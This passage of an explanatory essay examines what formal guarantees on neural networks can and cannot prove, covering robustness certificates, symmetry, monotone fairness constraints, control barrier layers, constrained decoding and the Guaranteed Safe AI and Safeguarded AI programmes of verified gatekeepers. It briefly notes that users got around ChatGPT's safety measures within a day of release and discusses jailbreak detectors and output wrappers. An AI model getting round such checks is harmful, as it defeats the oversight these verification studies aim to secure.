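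A larger study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tested whether robust networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. It took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed. For example, one network might favor "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

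Each network agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. This is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so their agreement with people had to average about 50%. One network could still have scored around 86% at the others' expense, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often.

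Neither study used certified networks, and Reznik and colleagues' pictures were not small alterations of real photographs, so the robust training did not cover them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) gives evidence that robustness helps, reporting that the image changes robust networks don't respond to are on average easier to interpret than those an ordinary network doesn't respond to. Robust training seems to remove some of the differences between networks and human vision but leave many others.

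### The upside-down 6

The designer of a network with exact symmetry must choose which transformations the symmetry covers, although there is no radius to choose. Half turns are the wrong choice if the network must tell a 6 from a 9, because a half turn changes one into the other.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error that such a mismatch causes when the output is a number. The mean squared error of an invariant network is at least the variance of the true answers within each set of transformed inputs, averaged over the sets. For example, if an image stands for 6 one way up and 9 the other, and both are equally common, the best single answer is 7.5, which leaves an error of 2.25 that training cannot reduce. A classifier that must give both orientations the same label is wrong half the time.

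In Cohen and Welling's test on rotated digits, a network that was invariant under quarter turns misclassified only 2.28% of the images. If it had been unable to tell 6s from 9s, it would have got about half of them wrong, or about 10% of all digits. The benchmark keeps each digit's original label after rotating it, and details of the handwriting usually show which digit the writer meant. The test therefore measures how well the network identifies the digit someone wrote, which may differ from the digit a reader would see after the rotation.

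### Counting character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who developed the edit-distance certificates for text mentioned earlier, count single-character insertions, deletions and replacements (the Levenshtein distance). Their classifier turns each character into a list of numbers, slides filters five or ten characters wide along the text, applies ReLU and adds up the results. If one edit can change the margin between two classes by at most $G$, the certified number of edits is the margin divided by $G$, rounded down.

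The table gives results for one version of the classifier, averaged over three training runs. The exhaustive check ran the classifier on every text one edit away, which can be more than 85,000 texts for a single news item. The fake-news figures come from only 50 articles.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Correct after any one edit, exhaustive check (%) | Reported certified accuracy, one edit (%) | Reported certified accuracy, two edits (%) |
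|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 69.6 | 54.4 | 34.5 | 12.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| Long film reviews | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 6.8 |

The formula for $G$ is sound for replacements but not for insertions and deletions, which shift the later characters relative to the earlier ones. For example, a filter of width ten could have a first weight of 1, a last weight of −1 and zeros between them, with "a" encoded as 1 and "b" as 0. For a text of "ab" repeated ten times, the sum after ReLU is 10. Inserting another "a" in the middle lowers the sum to 6, although the formula gives a maximum change of 2. The figures in the last two columns are therefore unproven. They may still be true of these classifiers, since accuracy under actual attacks stayed above them.

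Even if the formula were corrected, edit distance might still be the wrong measure of how much a sentence's meaning changes. Two insertions turn "safe" into "unsafe", and one replacement turns "now approved" into "not approved". Going from "safe" to "secure" takes four edits but barely changes the meaning. Suppose a classifier sorts inspection reports by whether they describe a bridge as safe. A certificate for two edits on "the bridge is safe" would guarantee the same label for "the bridge is unsafe", so the certified accuracy for such sentences at distance two should be zero.

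Counting edits works better for other tasks, such as classifying news by topic, because changing two characters rarely turns a sports story into a business story. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to certify, and suggested that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. This is plausible for topics, but adding the word "not" can still reverse a long report's conclusion.

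### Looking for a better distance

Pixels and characters are crude units for measuring distance, but Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a distance good enough to close the gap is as hard as the original task. They consider a distance good enough if every input with the same true label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than every input with a different label. Given such a distance, a program could store one labeled example of each class, give any new input the label of the nearest example, and always be right. Conversely, a perfect classifier supplies such a distance, which is 0 for two inputs it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

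A less ambitious guarantee covers only particular changes that designers believe are harmless. Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of an image, because these change too many pixels. Randomized smoothing can cover some such changes directly. For brightness, the classifier votes over copies of the image, each with one random amount $b$ added to every color value, where $b$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Successive brightness changes add up, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's formula applies to $b$ in place of the pixels. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certificate covers every brightness change of up to 0.465, provided the program doesn't cut off values below 0 or above 1. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.465 is a Euclidean distance of about 180, far more than any ball certificate covers.

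The certificate covers only brightness. It also assumes that brightness never affects the label, which is false if the task is to tell day from night. Adding a constant to the pixel values doesn't reproduce the shadows that real lighting casts. Rotation is harder to certify this way because interpolation makes two 10-degree turns produce slightly different pixels from one 20-degree turn, and the proof must allow for the difference.

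Weather has no simple formula, but a second network can learn to imitate it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a model $G(x, \delta)$ that varies an image $x$ as the setting $\delta$ changes, for example by adding snow. The thesis behind the method is that the label stays the same for every allowed $\delta$, and its use there is in training, not in certificates. The product rule shows what a certificate would look like. If $G$ changes the image by at most $L_G$ per unit of $\delta$, a classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$ and margin $M$ keeps its prediction for every change in $\delta$ smaller than

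$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,L_G}.$$

The guarantee covers the snow that $G$ can produce, which may differ from real snow. If $G$ produces snow so thick that it hides a stop sign, the guarantee still requires the answer "stop sign".

For text, some designers measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toxic-text detector if it correctly classifies every point in a small box around the input text's embeddings. This definition assumes that every point in the box has the same true label. Most of these points don't correspond to any text, and a paraphrase of the input can lie far outside the box.

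Even when only one word is swapped, someone has to judge from the task whether the output should change. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) defines invariance relative to a chosen set of admissible changes. In its fairness example, replacing "he" with "she" in a request for a recommendation letter should produce an equivalent letter, apart from "legitimate, task-relevant differences". The same swap in a question about a drug's risks during pregnancy may call for a different answer.

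## Why the guarantees stop short of meaning

The mismatches between proofs and human judgment have a general cause that better layers would not remove. An architecture guarantees a property only if every function it can compute has that property, and many of those functions give harmful or false answers. To exclude them, a designer would have to define harm or falsehood precisely in terms of pixels or tokens, which nobody knows how to do. Even a perfect definition of this kind would fail whenever the right answer depends on facts outside the input.

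### What a universal architecture can guarantee

The following argument is an inference from the definition of a guarantee and the universality theorems. None of the cited works states it in this form.

Let $C$ be the set of all continuous functions that have the property a designer wants, such as never decreasing when a chosen input increases. Suppose an architecture is a universal approximator for $C$ on a closed and bounded set $K$ of inputs and also guarantees a further property $P$. Suppose also that if a sequence of functions with $P$ converges uniformly on $K$ to a function $g$, then $g$ has $P$ too.

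Let $g$ be any function in $C$. For every whole number $n$, some setting of the weights gives a function $f_n$ within $1/n$ of $g$ everywhere on $K$. Every $f_n$ has $P$, because the architecture guarantees it. Since limits preserve $P$, $g$ also has $P$. Every function in $C$ therefore has $P$, so the "further" property already followed from the definition of $C$.

Sartor and colleagues proved that their monotone networks can approximate every continuous monotone function. The architecture therefore can't guarantee a lender that anyone who has never been bankrupt will get a risk score below 0.9. The constant function 1 is monotone and breaks this rule, and some setting of the network's weights comes within 0.05 of that function, which gives everyone a score of at least 0.95.

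If every function in a convergent sequence satisfies an equality between outputs, or an inequality that allows equality, then so does the limit. Invariance, Lipschitz bounds, monotonicity and independence from later tokens are all conditions of this kind. A strict inequality may fail in the limit. For example, $x/n$ rises strictly for every $n$, but its limit is flat. An architecture can therefore guarantee a strict rise and still be universal for functions that may stay level, but the guaranteed rise can be too small to matter. As in the lender's example, we can also argue without limits. If some function in $C$ breaks a rule, and every function within a small distance of it does too, then some weights break the rule.

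The argument doesn't apply to an architecture that is not universal for its class. Such an architecture guarantees an additional property. For example, non-negative weights with ReLU guarantee a convex output. An extra restriction could in principle exclude exactly the harmful functions, but the designer would have to know which functions those are.

### A model that complies with every request

A simple example, also inferred from the definitions, does not require a universality theorem. Let $f(x)$ be a model's decision about a request $x$, with 1 for "comply" and 0 for "refuse". A model that complies with every request computes the constant function $f(x) = 1$, which has all four of the main guaranteed properties.

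| Property | Condition | For the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | $f(T_g x) = f(x)$ | $1 = 1$ |
| 1-Lipschitz | $\lvert f(x) - f(x')\rvert \le \lVert x - x'\rVert$ | $0 \le \lVert x - x'\rVert$ |
| Monotonicity | $f(x) \le f(x')$ whenever $x \le x'$ | $1 \le 1$ |
| Causality | Changing later tokens leaves the output unchanged | $1 = 1$ |

An architecture that enforced all four properties at once would still allow this model. In most designs, setting the last layer's weights to zero and its offset to 1 is enough to produce it. Orthogonal weights cannot be zero, but a large offset has the same effect. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network assigns one score to "comply" and one to "refuse", and all inputs lie within distance 10 of some central input. The margin of "comply" over "refuse" can then differ from its value at the center by at most $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14.1. If the offset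 makes that margin 15 at the center, the network complies with every request.

The constant function 0, which refuses everything, also has all four properties, so the guarantees can't be used to distinguish a model that helps with any crime from one that refuses even harmless requests. An architecture hard-wired to refuse every request would guarantee that it never gives a harmful answer, but it would be useless.

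Compliant text is different for every request, so a language model can't produce it with a constant function. Of the four guarantees, language models normally have only causality, which excludes no text, because a product of next-token probabilities can reproduce any probability distribution over texts, including one that puts all its probability on lies.

### Consistency and correctness

All four properties compare one output of a network with another, which explains why they are provable. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) sorts the properties that researchers try to prove by how many runs it takes to expose a violation. One run is enough to show that a sorting program has returned an unsorted list, but exposing a violation of invariance, monotonicity or robustness at every input takes at least two. Causality belongs in the same group, since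 a violation consists of two texts with the same beginning and different early outputs.

If a property only compares a network's outputs with one another, a designer can prove it without knowing the right answer for any input. For the same reason, a network can have the property and still be wrong on every input, as long as its wrong answers are consistent with one another.

Some single-run properties are also easy to state. A sorted list must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order, and a program can check both conditions from the numbers alone. No comparable rule defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the difficulty comes from the task rather than from neural networks as such. Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

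They recommend specifying the whole system instead. For automatic emergency braking, the requirement is that whenever the car is moving,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{obstacle}}) > \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. This formula is about positions on the road, so nobody has to define what an obstacle looks like. But to prove it, one has to know how often and in what situations the camera network misses an obstacle. Seshia and colleagues derived conditions on the network's inputs from such requirements, and they describe these conditions as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

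They also propose a version of robustness that compares scenes instead of images. Let $s$ describe a scene (which cars and cyclists are present, and where), and let $R(s)$ be the image a camera would take of it. The network should satisfy

$$s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')).$$

This is much closer to what people care about than a distance between pixels. But it depends on a faithful $R$, and Seshia and colleagues call the first attempts to build one very preliminary. The formula also compares outputs only with other outputs, so a network that reports an empty road for every scene would satisfy it.

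### Writing down what is forbidden

If a designer had a program that could judge every answer, building in the guarantee would be easy. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe the construction. A judge $J(x, y)$ returns 1 if the output $y$ is acceptable for the input $x$, and the system releases

$$y' = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } J(x, f(x)) = 1, \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

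where $y_0$ is a stock answer that the judge always accepts. This is a wrapper, and its guarantee holds for every setting of the weights in $f$. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is defining $J$ in the first place.

A list of banned phrases gives the wrapper a perfectly precise test. The wrapper can then guarantee that no answer contains a listed phrase, but it still lets paraphrases through. Writing out a complete table of acceptable answers is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{225}$ texts of 50 tokens. A specification always exists mathematically, since any way of labeling a finite set of texts is one, but designers don't have one short enough to write down and check.

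Social concepts such as fairness can have exact definitions, and Seshia and colleagues list several. One requires similar people to get similar decisions, another requires a given decision to be equally likely for every group, and a third requires the decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Someone still has to choose among these definitions and decide who counts as similar. The third definition also requires a causal model of how group membership affects the rest of a person's life, and the input doesn't contain that model.

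*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls the need to formalize properties the primary obstacle in current verification, and suggests using a second, specialized network in place of a handwritten definition. For example, a verifier might prove that a car's controller brakes whenever a stop-sign detector reports a stop sign. This proof is only about the detector's output, so it doesn't cover a real stop sign that the detector misses.

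Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That proof alone doesn't show the limits are fundamental, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and programs still do it for many small networks. NP-completeness also describes how hard it is to check a property that has already been stated, but the harder problem with harm and truth is stating the property in the first place.

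### The same text in different situations

Even a complete table of texts would give wrong answers, because the same text can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. "The bridge is open" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, after a flood. A model whose input contains neither the date nor the news gives the same answer on both days.

For harm, the relevant fact may be who is asking. Suppose 2% of the people who ask how to open a certain lock are burglars, and all of them send the same words. If the model answers with probability $q$, the share of people it treats wrongly is

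$$0.02\,q + 0.98\,(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = 1$, where it is 2%. No choice of weights can do better. This calculation, which no cited work makes for this case, has the same form as the error bound for an image that stands for 6 one way up and 9 the other. Adding the asker's identity to the input would help only if the information were reliable, and a burglar can type "I am the owner".

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) illustrate the general point with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They also consider requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. "Harm" is also vague, and people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

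In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson extends the problem to misinformation. A user can post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or mail it to a stranger, and the developer cannot know in advance whose beliefs it will affect. A true statement or a genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Even a rule that blocked false sentences without error would miss these cases.

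Software has the same problem. A commenter on Dickson's post asks how anyone could prove that a program never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The harm depends on the other server, so the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People discussing AI safety often cite Rice's theorem, from computability theory, as proof that no one can guarantee good behavior. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) gives the usual statement of the theorem: every nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, is undecidable. A property is extensional if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable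 if no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the program has it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever gives a harmful answer. For any program $M$ and input $i$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ on $i$ and then, if $M$ finishes, gives a harmful answer. The new program would give a harmful answer exactly when $M$ finishes on $i$, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

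Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network of fixed size, because such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. If its input has $L$ bits, a checker with a precise rule can try all $2^L$ inputs. Melo and colleagues use the theorem to show that the question is undecidable for arbitrary AI systems, but they concede that it is decidable but intractable for these networks.

The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs and programs designed to be provable. Melo and colleagues conclude from it that alignment should come from the architecture, which designers should build from parts and operations that provably preserve the desired property. They published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further, arguing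 that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

Undecidability can return when a network is only one part of a larger system. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* proves a version of Rice's theorem for a formal model of recurrent networks. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model in an open-ended loop, as in an AI agent, may never finish, and they propose a built-in limit on the number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this is not enough. Checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, though in the worst case at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. No procedure can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems, or whether a system that rewrites its own program will keep a property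 it has now. The point about self-rewriting is a fair objection to claims about self-modifying AI, but it doesn't apply to a network whose weights are frozen.

All these theorems assume that the property to be checked has already been defined. Even with unlimited computing time, a checker would still need a definition of what counts as harmful. Rice's theorem therefore does not explain why the guarantees in use do not cover meaning.

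### Training as an answer

A natural objection to the function-class argument is that nobody deploys a network with arbitrary weights. Training can produce a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, and it is no worse a model just because the same architecture with different weights would comply.

That is correct, but it concerns one setting of the weights, which the next round of training can change. The evidence also comes mostly from tests. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but that users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

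Random testing can support a statistical claim if future inputs resemble the tests. A car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without one. A million miles without a failure is therefore weaker evidence than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest when they say the car probably fails less than once per million miles. The estimate also becomes unreliable when an attacker searches for bad inputs, because the inputs no longer resemble the tests.

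Verifying the trained weights would avoid sampling, but the verifier would need the missing specification. Training doesn't require one because the model learns from examples of good and bad answers. The examples show what people want in those cases, and the model must generalize to the rest.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving properties of a network's effects on the world, rather than of the network itself. Their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes the effects of each output mathematically. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, they note, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, though the outcome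 is often what matters.

In some versions, the system releases an output only after the verifier approves it. The guarantee then comes from a wrapper around the network, so it holds for any weights, including after retraining. It can still fail if the world model or the specification is wrong.

The framework allows for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

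$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. Long plans therefore require an extremely accurate world model. For human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible actions instead of a single prediction, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is safer, but a large enough set would make almost any useful output unprovable.

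Proponents of safety guarantees based on world models give two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. The second answer has a gap, because a system may act on knowledge that neither it nor anyone else can put into a form people can check.

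Specifications can also fail because designers often replace a concept like harm with something easier to measure. The substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it. The framework's scale runs from no specification to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues expect quick results mainly from narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

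### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI models for the program and expanded its plans for mathematical tools. David Dalrymple, the program's director at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialized ones. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favored a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of power grids, water systems and other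 infrastructure.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. Her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the program moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. The program also no longer counts on a timely international consensus about gatekeepers. It is focusing first on cybersecurity, where there is evidence that verified software can resist real attacks. In an earlier US military program, verified components withstood expert attackers on systems that included a crewed helicopter.

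Computer code is a sensible place to start. A programming language has exact rules, so a world model for a program can be nearly complete, and "this program never reads memory outside its own area" is a precise requirement. The change also means the research program's first results will have little bearing on harmful advice or false statements from a chatbot.

### Critics of the programme and their opponents

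Dickson doubts that proofs can cover physical outcomes. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a verification tool had ruled out certain failures from bugs in the onboard software. It did not rule out a failed landing or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. Biology is even harder. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

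One commenter objects that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the real one, since a synthesizer can refuse certain known pathogens without a simulation of a human body. This is a good defense of the narrow version, where the specification is a list of forbidden sequences. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that bounds the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence. Dickson's objection applies to that system because a list isn't enough to assess a new sequence.

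Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark's co-author on one of the papers Dickson criticizes, replies that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, and that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the laws of physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which has to be observed. The laws of physics also don't define harm. When another commenter asks whether anyone could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro describes the narrower aim of protecting software, hardware and cryptographic keys from attack by AI.

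Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort into studying the threats directly. The objection is strong for domains such as conversation, where nobody has a good model, but weaker for power grids or aircraft controllers, where engineers have tested their models against measurements for decades.

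Dickson also asks how a user could know that a proof applies to the chatbot they are using over the internet. Ammann lists this among the program's open problems and points to cryptographic methods that might help. Ammann also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine themselves.

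## Attempts to guarantee something closer to meaning

Some built-in guarantees cover things people care about, such as how a model treats an applicant or how close a robot gets to a wall. This is possible because one of the network's inputs or outputs already represents the relevant quantity. If one input is a student's grade average, for example, a rule about grades becomes a rule about one number, and nobody has to define grades in terms of pixels. The proof is about that number, so it applies to the student's actual grades only if the person or system that supplied the number did so accurately.

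### Rules for treating applicants fairly

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) uses monotonicity to enforce rules such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". "Deontological" means the rules apply to each decision, whatever the overall results.

They trained models on the records of 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, using only undergraduate grade average and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). A school that used the predictions to choose students would have penalized some applicants for having higher grades or scores. At an LSAT score of 15, an ordinary neural network predicted a better chance of passing for a grade average of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. At a grade average of 2.5, it predicted a better chance for an LSAT score of 10 than for one of 15. Boosted trees made similar mistakes.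 The data contained few students in some of these ranges, so the models may have fitted noise.

Their constrained model adds two curves, one for each input:

$$f = c_1(\text{grade average}) + c_2(\text{LSAT score}).$$

Each curve can change shape during training without ever decreasing. Raising the grade average changes only the first term and cannot lower it, so the prediction cannot drop either. Monotone networks offer the same guarantee with more flexible functions.

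The constrained model was right about 94.97% of test students and the ordinary network about 94.89%. This is weak evidence that fairness does not reduce accuracy. In the full data set, 94.86% of students passed, so a model that always predicted a pass would do almost as well as either. The difference between the two models is about four students in a test set of roughly 5,400.

For credit-card customers in Taiwan, an unconstrained model with two inputs predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on payments than for those two or three months behind. The constraint removed this reversal without lowering accuracy. With all 24 inputs, six of them constrained, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance because training accuracy hardly changed, but it amounts to about 70 more errors among 6,000 test customers, so the test would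 be worth repeating on another random split. For funding requests from schools, a constraint that favored poorer schools and projects reaching more students did not change ranking quality.

The guarantee applies to recorded grades, and equal grades may not reflect equal work. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. If its students were unusually good, a model could be accurate in scoring a 2.7 above a 3.5, but the constraint would prevent it from doing so. A college can also raise the predictions for its students by inflating their grades, without teaching them anything more.

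The constraint also requires an input with a meaningful direction, such as years of experience, where more may count in an applicant's favor. A brighter pixel has no such meaning, and Wang and Gupta note that the constraint doesn't apply directly to photographs, voice signals or addresses.

### Why group averages can still differ

A monotonicity guarantee applies when the other inputs are fixed, but real groups usually differ in several inputs at once. Suppose an admissions score must never be lower for a poorer student than for a richer one with the same test result. The numbers in this table are invented.

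| Group | Score with a high test result | Score with a low test result | Share with a high result | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 80 | 40 | 90% | 76 |
| Poorer students | 85 | 45 | 10% | 49 |

The model always gives a poorer student a score five points higher than a richer student with the same test result. Yet the poorer group's average score is 27 points lower, because most of its members have low test results. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Although the rule holds for every individual, a school that admits the students with the highest scores will still admit mostly richer students.

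Wang and Gupta prove a limit on the gap for scores that are never negative. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between the shares of the two groups that have a given test result $t$. Then

$$\sum_t f(t,\text{rich})\,P(t \mid \text{rich}) \;\le\; \sum_t f(t,\text{poor})\,P(t \mid \text{rich}) \;\le\; C \sum_t f(t,\text{poor})\,P(t \mid \text{poor}).$$

The first step uses monotonicity, and the second uses the definition of $C$. The richer group's average is therefore at most $C$ times the poorer group's. In the example, $C$ is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the theorem allows the richer group an average of up to 441, a bound far too loose to be useful. The bound is informative only when the groups have similar test results.

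In the school-funding data, the constraint reduced the largest gap between poverty levels from 0.0070 to 0.0002 with two inputs, but only from 0.0075 to 0.0026 with 28. Wang and Gupta suspect that the limit weakens as inputs are added, because the groups can then differ in more ways.

Equal averages don't guarantee fair individual decisions either. In another of their examples, a sports team accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If men and women had the same height distribution and the cutoff were the median, both groups would have the same acceptance rate, but the team would accept a tall man and reject an equally tall woman.

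### Keeping a machine within physical limits

A controller's outputs often have a direct physical meaning, such as a speed or a steering angle, so an output layer can enforce limits on them. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend the correction for a single limit to several limits that can change with the input. If $y$ is the raw output, and each entry of $Ay$ must lie between a lower limit in $l$ and an upper limit in $u$, the layer returns

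$$y' = y + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\; l - Ay) - \max(0,\; Ay - u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^{\mathsf{T}}(AA^{\mathsf{T}})^{-1}.$$

Suppose the first output must be at least $x$ times the second, where $x$ is the network's input. At $x = 1$, the raw output (3, 5) falls short by 2, and the layer returns (4, 4). At $x = 0$, the same raw output meets the requirement, so the layer leaves it unchanged.

Multiplying both sides of the formula by $A$ shows that the limits hold. Since $AA^{+} = I$, any entry of $Ay$ below its lower limit moves up to that limit, any entry above its upper limit moves down to it, and the others stay the same. The proof requires that the limits don't conflict and that the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so $A$ can't have more rows than there are outputs. Min and Azizan also prove that the layer preserves universal approximation within the class of functions that meet the limits.

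A limit on one command doesn't by itself keep a machine safe, because safety depends on where a series of commands takes it. A control barrier function connects the two. It is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is never negative in states it counts as safe. The controller must choose commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Then $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it stays positive if it starts positive.

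For a robot driving toward a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. This distance shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the limit is 2 meters per second at a distance of 4 meters and 0.5 meters per second at a distance of 1 meter. If the network outputs a command of 3 meters per second at 4 meters, the layer lowers it to 2 meters per second. The condition is linear in the command here, as it is for many machines, so a layer like HardNet can enforce it.

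Min and Azizan tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to pass two obstacles. The cost in the table combines the controller's effort with the vehicle's distance from its target state.

| Controller | Cost | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller with a separate safety filter | 948 | 0 |
| Plain network | 422 | 158 |
| Network trained with a penalty term | 480 | 6.9 |
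| HardNet | 519 | 0 |

The barrier condition is stricter than avoiding the obstacles, so a network can violate it without colliding. In the plotted example, the network with the penalty avoids both obstacles.

The separate filter is safe but has almost twice the cost of HardNet. It makes the smallest possible correction to each command without considering the rest of the route. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls such corrections "myopic". In its simulations, controllers trained with the safety layer also performed better than those that used barrier functions only as a separate filter. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) also trains the barrier conditions themselves, so the limits adapt to the surroundings and are less cautious than fixed ones.

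These proofs assume an exact model of how the machine responds to commands. A wet floor or worn brake can make that model wrong. The proofs also assume the controller updates its commands continuously. If the robot's program froze for more than two seconds after setting the speed to 2 meters per second, the robot would hit the wall. With ten updates per second, the distance to the wall shrinks by at most 5% between updates, so the robot stays clear.

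The safety layer also has to get the distance $h$ from a sensor or another network. If a sensor reports 4 meters when the wall is 1 meter away, the layer allows four times the safe speed. Engineers can measure how often a laser rangefinder makes such errors. If a camera network supplies the distance, the guarantee depends on whether that network recognizes walls, which the safety layer can't check.

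### Output that fits a grammar

Language models often pass their output to other software that requires a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for named fields and their values. In constrained decoding, a program determines before each step which tokens could still lead to a valid text. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. Every finished output then fits the required grammar, whatever the model's weights. If generation stops early at a length limit, the output may be incomplete.

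Restricting a model's output to a required format guarantees its form but not its content. A well-formed tool call, in which a model asks a program to run a function, can still name the wrong function or pass it the wrong values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares tool calls made with and without such a restriction. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already produced valid calls every time without the restriction, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. The test compared the calls with expected answers and did not run the functions.

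*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores form and content separately for the same reason. Its first comparison of field values counted 10 correct answers as errors because of differences such as a missing period in a company's name. Correcting for these differences left 13 real errors in content.

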